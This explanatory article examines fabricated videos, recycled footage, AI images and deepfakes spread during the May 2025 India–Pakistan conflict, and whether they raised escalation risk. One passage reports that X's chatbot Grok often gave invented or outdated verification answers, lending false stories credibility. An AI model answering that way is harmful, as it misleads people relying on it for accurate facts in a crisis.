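# Disinformation and deepfakes in the May 2025 India–Pakistan conflict

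## The four-day conflict and why false reports were dangerous

From 7 to 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours, attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. During the conflict, social media users, television channels and sometimes officials passed on fabricated videos, old war footage with new captions and false news reports, which reached millions of people. A ceasefire ended the fighting on the fourth day, but observers still dispute how many aircraft each side lost, how many people died, and whether the false reports made the crisis more dangerous.

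The conflict has no agreed name. India calls its campaign Operation Sindoor, while Pakistan uses the name Marka-e-Haq. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary chose "Four-Day Conflict", partly because fewer than 200 people appear to have died and political scientists usually reserve the word "war" for fighting that kills more than a thousand combatants. His paper came out eighteen days after the ceasefire, and he expected later evidence to correct parts of it.

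### The course of the fighting

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and each administers part of it, separated by a military boundary called the Line of Control. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near the town of Pahalgam on the Indian side. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, and accused the Pakistani state of backing the attack. Pakistan denied involvement. It called the killings a "false flag" operation, meaning that India had staged them to blame Pakistan (McClafferty, 2026, *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*). Clary notes that India published little evidence of Pakistani involvement. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway, because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militant groups.

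| Date (2025) | Events | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam. | Who stood behind the gunmen |
| 23–24 April | India suspends the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers that the two countries share. Pakistan says it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. | |
| 7 May | Shortly after midnight India strikes nine sites that it links to militants, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. An air battle follows. | Who died at the nine sites; how many aircraft India lost |
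| 7–9 May | India reports waves of Pakistani drones on two successive nights, and sends its own drones against air-defence radars in Pakistan. | Whether Pakistan launched the first drones, which its military denied |
| Night of 9–10 May | India strikes at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. Pakistan fires ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. | Which side moved first that night; what damage Pakistan did |
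| 10 May, afternoon | The two armies' heads of military operations agree on a ceasefire by telephone. | Who asked for it, and how much the United States contributed |

Some American accounts date the start of the conflict to 6 May rather than 7 May because it was still afternoon in Washington when the first strikes fell. India avoided Pakistani military targets in those strikes and called its action "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". But two of the targets were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck since the 1971 war. By 10 May India was hitting air bases. No crewed aircraft appears to have entered the other side's airspace, so the two air forces fought at long range, out of sight of most witnesses. Artillery fire along the Line of Control drew less attention than the missiles, but Clary estimates that it killed more than 50 people, plausibly most of the dead.

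### The nuclear setting

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. Because the two countries share a border, a ballistic missile would need only minutes to reach a major city on the other side, compared with about half an hour for an intercontinental missile between Russia and the United States. India and Pakistan both have missiles and aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A government that detects one approaching may have no way to tell which kind it carries and very little time to find out.

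India's 2003 doctrine promises that it will not use nuclear weapons first, but reserves the option to use them in response to chemical or biological attacks. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are smaller, makes no such promise. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) reports that Pakistan's doctrine leaves open the use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear military threat. Pakistan's National Command Authority would make that decision. On 28 April, nine days before the Indian strikes, Pakistan's defence minister said that his country would use nuclear weapons only under "a direct threat to our existence".

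That phrase leaves the threshold vague, and this vagueness has influenced Indian decisions before. *Escalation Risks Rising?* (Ganguly and Warren, 2025) recounts that during the 1999 Kargil War, the Indian government forbade its air force to attack beyond the Line of Control, partly because it could not be sure what would provoke Pakistan. In 2025 the government lifted that restriction. Indian missiles were now landing inside Pakistan proper, where a rumour about what they had hit could imply that India had crossed the nuclear threshold. One rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. Clary found minimal evidence for it, and the Indian Air Force denied it.

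### Kinds of false content

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. For instance, Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that never happened.

Disinformation is false content spread with intent to deceive. One example is a forged front page of the British newspaper *The Daily Telegraph* that praised Pakistan's air force, since the forger knew it was false. Pakistan's foreign minister later quoted the page in the Senate. If he believed it was real, he was spreading misinformation, which is false content shared without intent to deceive.

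A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. One deepfake from the conflict appeared to show Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Recycled footage, which requires no AI, is real footage from another time or place presented as showing the current conflict. Users passed off a 2015 video as footage of the supposed strike on the Kirana Hills.

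Intent is usually the hardest of these to establish. At about 1:45 am on 10 May, the same military spokesman, this time in person, announced that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory, five of them on the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence of this and offers two explanations for the announcement. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for the ballistic missiles it was about to launch, which would make the announcement disinformation, or its officers may have misread signs of an imminent Indian attack. India did strike Nur Khan within the hour, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

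### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope and crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers important. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the American research organisation RAND (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), distinguishes three ways this happens.

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage. In the First World War Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British economy.
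- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the other side will see a threshold crossed. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. American leaders had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. China had tried to warn them, too subtly, and sent in its army.
- **Accidental escalation:** an error, malfunction or other unplanned event crosses the threshold. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin its bombing campaign against British cities.

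Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation require different remedies. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they do little against inadvertent escalation, because a government that does not know it is near a threshold has no reason to hold back. Morgan and colleagues write that such an adversary must be "enlightened" before deterrence can come into play. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and careful procedures.

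False reports could do harm by each of these routes, but they are best suited to causing inadvertent escalation, because accurate information is what prevents it. If a government believes an invented report of an attack and retaliates, it thinks its reply is measured. The other government knows that it made no such attack, sees an unprovoked strike, and may respond in turn. Missiles take only minutes to arrive, so neither has long to check. A government that already wants to escalate can also use an invented attack as an excuse, and a false warning can lead a nervous air-defence crew to fire at the wrong aircraft. These are possibilities, and showing that any of them occurred in May 2025 would require evidence of what leaders and commanders believed at the time.

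### Official claims and missing evidence

In this conflict, official statements were often no better supported than the rumours people would normally check against them. Clary describes the data quality problems in both traditional and social media as "extraordinary". He finds that Pakistan made many claims it could not substantiate, some plausible and others apparently fictitious. He judges that India was more restrained but also claimed without evidence to have shot down Pakistani aircraft. Layton (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force, likewise writes that active disinformation hindered understanding of the conflict at the time.

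The drone attacks show how an official denial could change what the public thought was happening. Videos and witnesses confirm that Indian air defences were firing on the nights of 7–8 and 8–9 May, although Clary found no images of drone debris in India from the mornings after. Until the last night of the conflict, Pakistan's military denied making any drone attacks on India. When India sent drones against Pakistani radars on the morning of 8 May, Indian officials described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their military's denial saw the Indian drones as new aggression rather than a reply.

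India at first would not say whether it had lost any aircraft. An air force officer told reporters on 11 May that losses are part of combat and that all the pilots were home, which Clary calls a "non-denial denial". There was already fairly strong physical evidence of Indian losses. *The Washington Post* identified three crash sites in India from photographs and video, and recognised two of the wrecks as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, French types that it said Pakistan does not operate. Since neither side's crewed aircraft had crossed the border, wreckage in India was very probably Indian. Video of a fourth possible site appeared later. On 31 May India's Chief of Defence Staff acknowledged losses without giving a number, and rejected Pakistan's figure of six.

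Pakistan first claimed that India had lost five aircraft, then six. Niazi (2026), writing for a Pakistani air-power think tank, puts the number at seven, including four Rafales. Ganguly and Warren conclude that India probably lost at least four, with a fifth possible, and that the claim of six is likely false. India made further admissions bit by bit. *Decoding defeat*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, presents these admissions as proof of an Indian defeat. It quotes an Indian officer who blamed the losses on political orders not to attack Pakistani military sites and air defences.

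India's claims about Pakistani losses have grown too. The head of the Indian Air Force put them at about a dozen aircraft but offered no evidence, Sen (2025) reports in *India Says It Destroyed US, China-Made Jets in Pakistan Conflict*. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), an Indian defence ministry report claims that a missile shot down one of these aircraft from 314 kilometres away, a world record. President Trump said in July 2026 that 11 jets were downed but did not say whose, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Claims 11 Jets Were Downed in India-Pakistan Conflict Last Year* (2026).

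Satellite images can show damage on the ground if the warhead was large enough. India released images of nine of the eleven sites it said it had struck on 10 May, and commercial satellites confirmed damage at most of the air bases. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases, but no available image shows it. Clary points out that the largest Pakistani drone whose debris turned up in India carries a small warhead, perhaps a tenth of the size of those on India's cruise missiles, so a hit might not be visible from space. Pakistan's ballistic missiles carry much larger warheads, so the lack of visible damage suggests that most or all of them missed or that India intercepted them. It is only weak evidence that the drones missed.

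Almost all the death tolls come from official statements. India said that its first strikes killed more than 100 terrorists, and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Pakistan reported 31 dead on 8 May and later 40, and said all were civilians. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack and its authorities had worked to empty the likely targets. Pakistan acknowledged 13 deaths among its military, whereas India claimed 35 to 40. Pakistan claimed to have killed at least 25 Indian soldiers, but India's National War Memorial lists six service members, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

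The argument about aircraft resumed in November 2026, when a directory from the aviation publisher FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reports that the same directory cut Pakistan's Erieye radar planes from nine to seven, so each side had a figure to use against the other. A count of active aircraft does not explain why any of them left the list. India's defence ministry replied that all 36 of the Rafales it bought are intact, according to Sipai's *ભારતના 36માંથી 4 રાફેલ જેટ ગુમ?* (2026).

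## What was fabricated and how it spread

False content about the conflict took four main forms: recycled footage, video-game clips, AI-generated images and deepfakes. Indian and Pakistani users produced all four. Recycled footage takes the least work, and fact-checkers found it most often.

### Recycled footage and video games

Many of the recycled clips came from Gaza. Aaj Tak, ABP News and other Indian outlets aired footage of Israeli air strikes from October 2023 as Indian strikes on Pakistan, according to *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025), a review by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM. India's ruling party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), shared a montage that actually showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli air base. In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) in Washington,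 Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) found footage of the war in Ukraine captioned as Indian air operations in Kashmir, and footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia captioned as an Indian aircraft carrier destroying the port of Karachi.

Pakistani users often shared pictures of wrecked aircraft. Two photographs said to show downed Rafales were of older Indian jets that had crashed in 2021 and 2024. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in Britain, reports that one of them drew 611,000 views for a self-described independent journalist in Pakistan, who told critics that the image was "illustrative". Other accounts presented an oil tanker explosion in Dubai as a strike on Indian bases.

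When a false claim uses footage of a real explosion, the footage looks authentic, so a fact-checker usually has to find the original clip. BOOM traced a video of supposed damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base to the airport in Khartoum, partly because the word "Sudan" was visible on an aircraft's tail. The two air forces fought at long range, so there were few real pictures of the fighting to compare with the fakes.

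Some of the false images and footage came from video games. An X user posted a flight-simulator clip, claiming it showed Pakistani jets being shot down over Bhuj in western India, and it gained 2.2 million views. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from Arma 3, a realistic military game. ISD found that the post had 2.4 million views. EBU Spotlight's *Operation Sindoor drives misinformation online* reports that BBC Verify traced photographs of a supposed Pakistani raid on Indian air bases to another game, Battlefield 3.

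### AI images and deepfakes

AI-generated images cannot be traced to an original. Indian accounts circulated an AI-generated image of Prime Minister Narendra Modi directing Pakistan's army chief to sign the ceasefire. Pakistani accounts circulated the forged *Daily Telegraph* front page, which CSOH also classifies as AI-generated.

The deepfakes mostly showed leaders admitting defeat. One showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding to India, while others showed Modi, his home minister and his foreign minister apologising to Pakistan. Similar deepfakes appeared after the fighting ended. In one, a video of India's Chief of Defence Staff, Dawn found signs of manipulation beginning about 28 seconds in, after which he appeared to discuss losing Rafales. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani group, examined a similar clip of India's army chief "admitting" the loss of six jets and found that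 most of his speech was authentic and only the admission was fake.

### How common each kind was

CSOH's researchers collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and examined 437 on X in more detail. Of those, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts and 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction or context that X users add to a post.

These percentages describe a sample built from fact-checkers' reports. The researchers took keywords and hashtags from reports by Alt News, BOOM, AFP and BBC Verify, then searched for matching posts. Posts were therefore more likely to enter the sample if they resembled something a fact-checker had already chosen to examine. The sample can show that AI content existed and that some of it spread widely, but not what share of all false content was AI-generated. The 41% figure also has no baseline, because the researchers did not report what share of all posts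 about the conflict came from verified accounts.

In 2026, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, published *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, for which Khan, Khan and colleagues gathered about 1,100 posts, most of them from Indian accounts. CSOH supplied the Indian data, so this study is not independent of CSOH's own. The total includes hate speech as well as false claims, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how prevalent disinformation was.

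| Source | What it counted | How it chose | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSOH | 1,200 posts, 437 of them on X | Keywords from fact-checkers' reports | On X, 41% from verified accounts, 17% with a Community Note |
| ISD | False claims on X, 6–11 May | Claims already disproved, then the posts with most engagement | Single posts with up to 2.9 million views |
| Digital Rights Foundation | About 1,100 posts on six platforms, May–December 2025 | Posts its researchers classed as false, hateful or AI-generated | Most posts from Indian accounts |
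| BOOM | Its own 101 fact-checks in May 2025 | Its editors' choice of what to check | 64.4% on old or unrelated material, 13 checks on AI |

Of the 101 fact-checks that BOOM published in May, 65 (64.4%) concerned old or unrelated material. However, 32 of the 101 were not about the conflict. Even if all 32 were among the 65, 33 of the 69 checks on the conflict (48%) would have dealt with old or unrelated material. At most 13 of the 69 (19%) concerned AI. Recycled material therefore clearly outnumbered AI content in BOOM's fact-checks, though these cover only a selection of the claims that circulated. Private messages are even harder to count, and fact-checkers say that much of what began on X moved to WhatsApp.

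### The spokesman who "admitted" losing two jets

A video that appeared on 8 May seemed to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference he gave on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. A detection tool rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the footage mostly real. Chatterjee reports in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, also found that the voice was synthetic and the mouth movements did not match it.

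People disagreed about how convincing the fake video of the Pakistani general was. In *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025), Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation, called the lip sync "nearly perfect" and said that only the dialect of Urdu gave the clip away. Alt News, however, became suspicious because the lips did not match the audio. The script was also odd, because the Pakistani general used India's name for the campaign, "Operation Sindoor".

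Several Indian newsrooms accepted the video as genuine the same day. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, while The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published stories saying that Pakistan had admitted the losses. News18 Bangla, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal later removed their reports, and The Times of India rewrote its headline and text at the same web address. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, corrected the claim on 8 May in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*, and BOOM did the same early the next afternoon.

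The correction had little effect on X. ISD found that the most-viewed post of the video had 824,800 views and 1,300 likes by 14 May, and the next had 365,000 views and 1,500 likes. Both came from verified accounts, and neither carried a Community Note. The figure of 700,000 sometimes given for this video must refer to views, since a post with so few likes would not have hundreds of thousands of shares. By contrast, a 1 May deepfake of President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" received a note within a day. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the deepfake of him harder to judge.

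### The ruined stadium

An AI image supposedly showed the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins after an Indian strike. CSOH recorded 9.6 million views for a single X post of the image, nearly twelve times as many as for the most-viewed spokesman video, along with 129,000 likes and 12,700 reposts. Copies spread to other platforms, and a second AI image showing the stadium damaged gained another million views.

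Neither post had a Community Note when CSOH published its study in mid-May. Fact-checkers had identified the spokesman's press conference and newsrooms had withdrawn their stories, but the stadium picture was still up without a label. It is unknown who generated it. X counts a view when it displays a post to someone, who may have scrolled past it or not believed it.

### The coup that did not happen

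Shortly after midnight on 9 May, an Indian journalist received a WhatsApp message claiming that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest and that a coup had begun. The journalist posted the claim on X, others copied it, and major Indian channels aired it. This account comes from Karishma Mehrotra's June 2025 investigation of Indian newsrooms for *The Washington Post*, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen journalists. Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* reproduces much of it.

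The Washington Post first wrote in its investigation that the message came from Prasar Bharati, India's state broadcaster, but later corrected this to say that it came from an individual employee, according to The Australia Today's *The Washington Post acknowledges incorrect reporting on Operation Sindoor*. The Post also withdrew statements that the channel TV9 Bharatvarsh had reported the surrender of Pakistan's prime minister and that Indian networks had aired footage from Sudan. Prasar Bharati says its own inquiry found no such message, Storyboard18 reports.

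The origin of the rumour remains uncertain, but the news coverage of it is documented. CSOH names Zee News and News18 India among the outlets that reported the coup. Alt News' *As Indian media made false, outrageous claims, PIB looked the other way* (2025) links to articles by Mathrubhumi, DNA and others that named a general who would supposedly replace Munir. A deputy editor at the Pakistani newspaper Dawn told BOOM that she had found no sign of a coup. Munir kept his post, and Pakistan soon promoted him to field marshal.

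### The captured pilot and other Pakistani fabrications

Pakistani accounts falsely claimed that Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh of the Indian Air Force had ejected from a crashing jet and that Pakistani forces had captured her. CSOH calls this the most sustained AI-driven campaign from the Pakistani side. It included fake images and videos of her in custody. The Digital Rights Foundation found versions on TikTok and YouTube that sexualised her or showed her as a reward for victory. Others showed Pakistani pilots offering a captive a cup of tea, a reference to an Indian pilot whom Pakistan captured in 2019.

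Al Jazeera repeated a rumour that an Indian woman pilot was in Pakistani custody. The Indian government's fact-checking unit rejected the claim on 12 May. According to the Digital Rights Foundation, officials on both sides eventually said it was false.

Among many other false claims, users shared near-identical posts saying that Indian soldiers had raised a white flag in the Chumar sector, along with a fabricated video of Indian troops surrendering. Samaa TV, GNN and Dunya News carried unverified claims, often with reused footage. The Guardian article *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* also mentions a supposed coup in the Indian army, which meant that people in both countries heard that the other's army was in revolt.

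The Guardian article reports that researchers found more misinformation on X from India than from Pakistan, and the Digital Rights Foundation's sample suggests the same. Neither comparison adjusts for India's population, which is about six times Pakistan's, so the higher total does not mean that Indian users were more likely to spread false posts.

### Influencers and television

Some influencers openly said they did not care whether posts were true. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, wrote, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it," and told readers to bury news that harmed India even if it was true. Another commentator, Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, praised X users who had spread stories of a coup and of attacks on Karachi and Lahore. When a Digital Rights Foundation researcher told users that a video was misused, one replied that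 it did not matter if the video was fake as long as it hurt the other side.

Statements like these are unusually good evidence that some accounts were willing to spread disinformation, but they do not show who invented a given story or whether the television journalists who repeated it knew it was false.

The Karachi story shows how a claim could pass from X to television. At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account posted that the whole port was "in ashes", and the post reached 2 million views. Just before midnight, a journalist at a Hindi channel told colleagues on WhatsApp that the Indian navy might attack imminently. Another replied "Karachi", and within minutes the channel was reporting a strike.

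ISD counted at least ten Indian news channels that carried the story, and attributed the coverage to the social media posts. Some journalists admitted to the Post that they had relied on influencers close to the ruling party, but one said that the navy and air force had confirmed the attack. India's military did not comment. On 9 May, the port's X account announced heavy damage, in a post that the port blamed on hackers. The port issued a formal denial that morning, after some Hindi newspapers had printed the story on their front pages.

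Most of the strikes came at night, but the Indian government generally waited until morning to brief the press, which left broadcasters with hours to fill. Modi did not speak publicly until two days after the ceasefire. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Jency Jacob, who runs BOOM, said that editors used to vet news before an anchor saw it, but many anchors now read out what arrives on their phones. A senior Indian security official told the Post that if junior government sources did spread falsehoods deliberately, it was to create "as much confusion as possible" for an enemy who was watching. He did not confirm that they had done so.

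False reports on Indian television also harmed people in India. Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a seminary teacher in Poonch, on the Indian side of Kashmir. Several channels called him a terrorist whom India had killed. In *How the Indian media's falsehoods impacted lives during its fighting with Pakistan* (Khandekar, 2025), a colleague says Iqbal died while trying to evacuate students. Local police dismissed the reports as baseless.

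### Platforms, censorship and fact-checkers

Pakistan lifted its ban on X on 7 May. Indian and Pakistani media agreed that the purpose was to contest India's version of events, though India Today called this propaganda and Samaa called it countering India's narrative. Lifting the ban gave Pakistani falsehoods a larger audience. It also let Pakistanis answer false reports about their own cities, which some residents did by posting videos of themselves calmly drinking tea.

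India blocked 17 Pakistani YouTube channels in late April, including that of Dawn, and during the fighting it ordered X to hide about 8,000 accounts from users in India, some of them belonging to Indians and Kashmiris. The government also blocked the Indian news site The Wire for about a day, until the site removed an article reporting Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made jet. Blocking may have kept some fabrications from Indian readers, but in this case it removed a report of a claim on which the government had been silent. Wreckage later supported the core of that claim.

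The government's fact-checkers were selective too. Alt News counted 68 fact-checks on the conflict from the Press Information Bureau between 7 and 16 May, and only two concerned media outlets. The unit warned the public about video-game footage but did not correct Aaj Tak, which had aired some. It blurred India Today's logo when it rejected a misquotation of India's foreign minister, but named Al Jazeera twice. Independent groups such as Alt News and BOOM corrected both Indian and Pakistani claims, but the volume was hard to keep up with. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 false posts by the end of 7 May.

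Community Notes sometimes appeared quickly. One post of the Philadelphia crash received a note within 40 minutes but still reached 2.9 million views. The Pakistani government's Arma 3 montage did not receive one for more than 20 hours. A photograph of a supposed Rafale wreck received a note within ten minutes, but by 27 May the note had disappeared without explanation.

Users also asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, whether clips and reports were real. Rizvi found that it often gave invented or outdated answers, which made false stories seem more credible. ISD found that it verified some claims only days later. Neither measured how often Grok was wrong. Its answers were unreliable partly because, in the first hours, it had little to draw on besides the posts, broadcasts and contradictory official statements that its users had seen.

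### Who coordinated the false content

The clearest evidence of coordination is the influencers' open appeals to spread damaging stories. On 12 May, CSOH found several prominent Indian accounts publishing near-identical posts about a radiation leak in Pakistan at around midnight and concluded that they were acting together. The Pakistani posts about the white flag also varied little. Matching posts published at the same time are suspicious, but people also copy viral posts, and the matches alone do not show whether anyone gave instructions, or who did.

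Claims about the Pakistani state have a similar weakness. A cybersecurity firm told Newslaundry (*Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news*, 2025) that accounts of Pakistani origin drove hashtag campaigns, including one that appeared more than 14,000 times and accused India of staging the Pahalgam attack. *Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that 75% of such posts came from accounts that had previously promoted pro-government or pro-military messages, but it credits only "several fact-checkers", so readers cannot check the figure. Those accounts may also belong to ordinary supporters. The Digital Rights Foundation calls its own findings on coordination indicative rather than conclusive.

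In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reported that Chinese accounts had spread AI images of jet wreckage from the conflict. The CSOH, ISD and Digital Rights Foundation studies report no Chinese network, although none of them set out to look for one. A Chinese campaign therefore remains an allegation. A picture of a wrecked Rafale is not enough to identify its source, because Pakistani accounts were posting such pictures from the first night.

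## Did the false content push the two states towards nuclear war?

No published evidence shows that a false report led India or Pakistan to order, widen or delay an attack in May 2025. Some researchers still think the false content could have led to a nuclear confrontation, while others see more danger in the strikes themselves. This disagreement is hard to settle while both governments keep their deliberations secret.

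### What researchers concluded

The most alarming assessment comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the world's nuclear arsenals. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, wrote that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. The paper is mainly about how military operations in areas such as cyberspace and outer space could lead to nuclear use. Wan gives the disinformation of May 2025 four sentences and cites two press articles, one in The Diplomat about the online conflict and one in The Times of India about the Indian military's efforts to rebut false news. Wan cites neither article for the sentence about nuclear confrontation and does not explain how the disinformation would have led to one. In the last of the four sentences, Wan warns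 that similar efforts could "more successfully obfuscate battlefield realities" in future, which implies that their success in 2025 was limited.

Matt Korda, who also works with SIPRI, had given a similar warning a month after the ceasefire. In SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), he said strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". He did not name the sites, the third parties or any false report.

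A year later, Kristensen and Korda wrote that India had struck air and missile bases with probable nuclear missions, but that both sides "took deliberate steps" to keep the conflict conventional. They still consider rapid, unexpected escalation to the nuclear level a serious concern. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the same judgement in one sentence. Neither account of the conflict mentions disinformation, but both are too brief for the omission to count as a retraction.

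The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) makes a stronger claim in *New Report* (2025), the announcement of its study, saying that false content "intensified bilateral tensions". Nabiya Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, calls the propaganda "strategic" and blames newsrooms as well as platforms. But CSOH's data consist of posts and their views, so they show how widely a claim spread, not whether it changed what either government did.

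McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and military personnel from India and Pakistan for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that works on nuclear risk. Eight of them said that the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were authentic. McClafferty describes misinformation and disinformation as "potential accelerants" of inadvertent escalation, but concludes that the escalation that occurred was mainly deliberate. India chose to strike deep inside Punjab and later to hit air bases, and Pakistan chose to respond with missiles. The interviews are better evidence of how each country's experts understood the crisis than of what serving commanders believed during it.

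McClafferty thinks both governments took these risks because they believed they could control them. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Two states that trust their nuclear weapons to prevent an all-out war may feel safer fighting a smaller one. Many Pakistani experts reject this description of their country's policy. Pakistan wants India to fear that a large conventional attack could lead to nuclear use, so that India does not attack at all.

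Clary's Stimson Center paper supports the view that both sides kept some control. He found less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier India–Pakistan crises, and evidence that each side calibrated its attacks, even though the other sometimes saw them as escalation. But he also considers it possible that American intelligence detected changes in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons on 8 or 9 May, which the public would not have seen.

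False reports can cause escalation only if they change the behaviour of someone who can order an attack. In May 2025, false reports could have done this in at least four ways.

### Leaders believe a fake

A commander who believes a false report of an attack may retaliate. Distrust makes this mistake more likely. McClafferty describes an "inherent bad faith" model, in which officials assume that the adversary means harm even when its actions are limited, so a report of an attack confirms what they already expected. An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region, argues that almost 80 years of rivalry and the speed of recent crises make fake news "especially destabilizing" there.

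Officials in both countries repeated false or misleading material. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted the forged *Daily Telegraph* page in the Senate, but only after the ceasefire. The page praised Pakistan's air force, so believing it would have given him no reason to attack anyone.

Several Indian outlets used footage of a 2023 naval drill to claim that the navy had attacked Karachi, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025). Kiren Rijiju, India's minister for parliamentary affairs, also reportedly posted an image from a 2023 naval drill. He does not sit on the cabinet committee that handles national security, and its members would have known whether the navy had attacked.

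The same problem applies to most of the widely shared fakes, which showed the sharer's own side winning. A government usually knows what its own forces have done. For the Karachi story to provoke retaliation, Pakistan's leaders would have had to believe it, and they could check it by telephoning the port.

The closest thing to evidence that a false story fed a military fear is a reported conversation on the morning of 10 May. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist whom Clary describes as close to the Modi government, reported that Pakistan's head of military operations had raised concerns with India about an imminent Indian attack on Karachi port. Indian channels had falsely reported such an attack on the night of 8 May, which may have contributed to the concern. But Indian warships were manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean, and that would have worried Pakistan anyway. The conversation does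 not appear in the timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave parliament, and Clary acknowledges that Gupta may have got some facts wrong. If the conversation took place, Pakistan responded to its fear by raising it with India.

The Pakistani military's false announcement that missiles had landed on Amritsar is another possible case. Its officers may have sincerely misread signs of an Indian attack at a critical moment, but nobody has traced such a mistake to a social media post or a broadcast. It could as easily have begun with a radar track or an intelligence report. Researchers would need an order, a log or testimony from someone involved to establish that a fake caused an attack, and none has been published.

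### The public demands more force

False reports can also affect leaders through public opinion. People may want the fighting to continue if they hear that their army is winning, or want revenge if they hear of an enemy atrocity. Leaders who have encouraged such stories may then find it politically damaging to stop fighting.

By denying its first drone attacks, Pakistan made India's drones on 8 May look unprovoked, which may have started this process. Clary reports that some of Pakistan's elite complained privately that day that the government should have hit back the night before. On the evening of 9 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation and said of India, "they should take a hit". Pakistan fired its ballistic missiles within hours.

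This sequence is consistent with public pressure, but Pakistan's military had its own reasons to attack. Clary infers that its leaders did not think shooting down Indian aircraft on 7 May was enough to deter India. They might have fired the missiles even if every Pakistani had known about the earlier drones. No published account shows a leader in either country ordering a strike because viewers demanded it.

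False claims of success may even have helped to end the fighting. McClafferty lists face-saving stories among the things that have helped India and Pakistan step back from past crises, because they let both governments avoid admitting defeat. Clary suggests that on 10 May the Pakistani military may have believed its missiles and drones had done enough to restore deterrence, although it had little time to find out what they had hit. Indian viewers had heard that Karachi was burning and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest, yet their government accepted a ceasefire within two days, and both governments then declared victory.

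Having a victory to announce was not always enough to stop the fighting, since Pakistan had one on 7 May and fought on. Claims of victory may also make the next crisis more dangerous. On 12 May Modi promised that India would answer any future terrorist attack with force and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan maintains that its own strikes proved India is not free to attack in this way. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because each side may take greater risks next time. The two governments' official accounts would create that danger even without fabricated videos.

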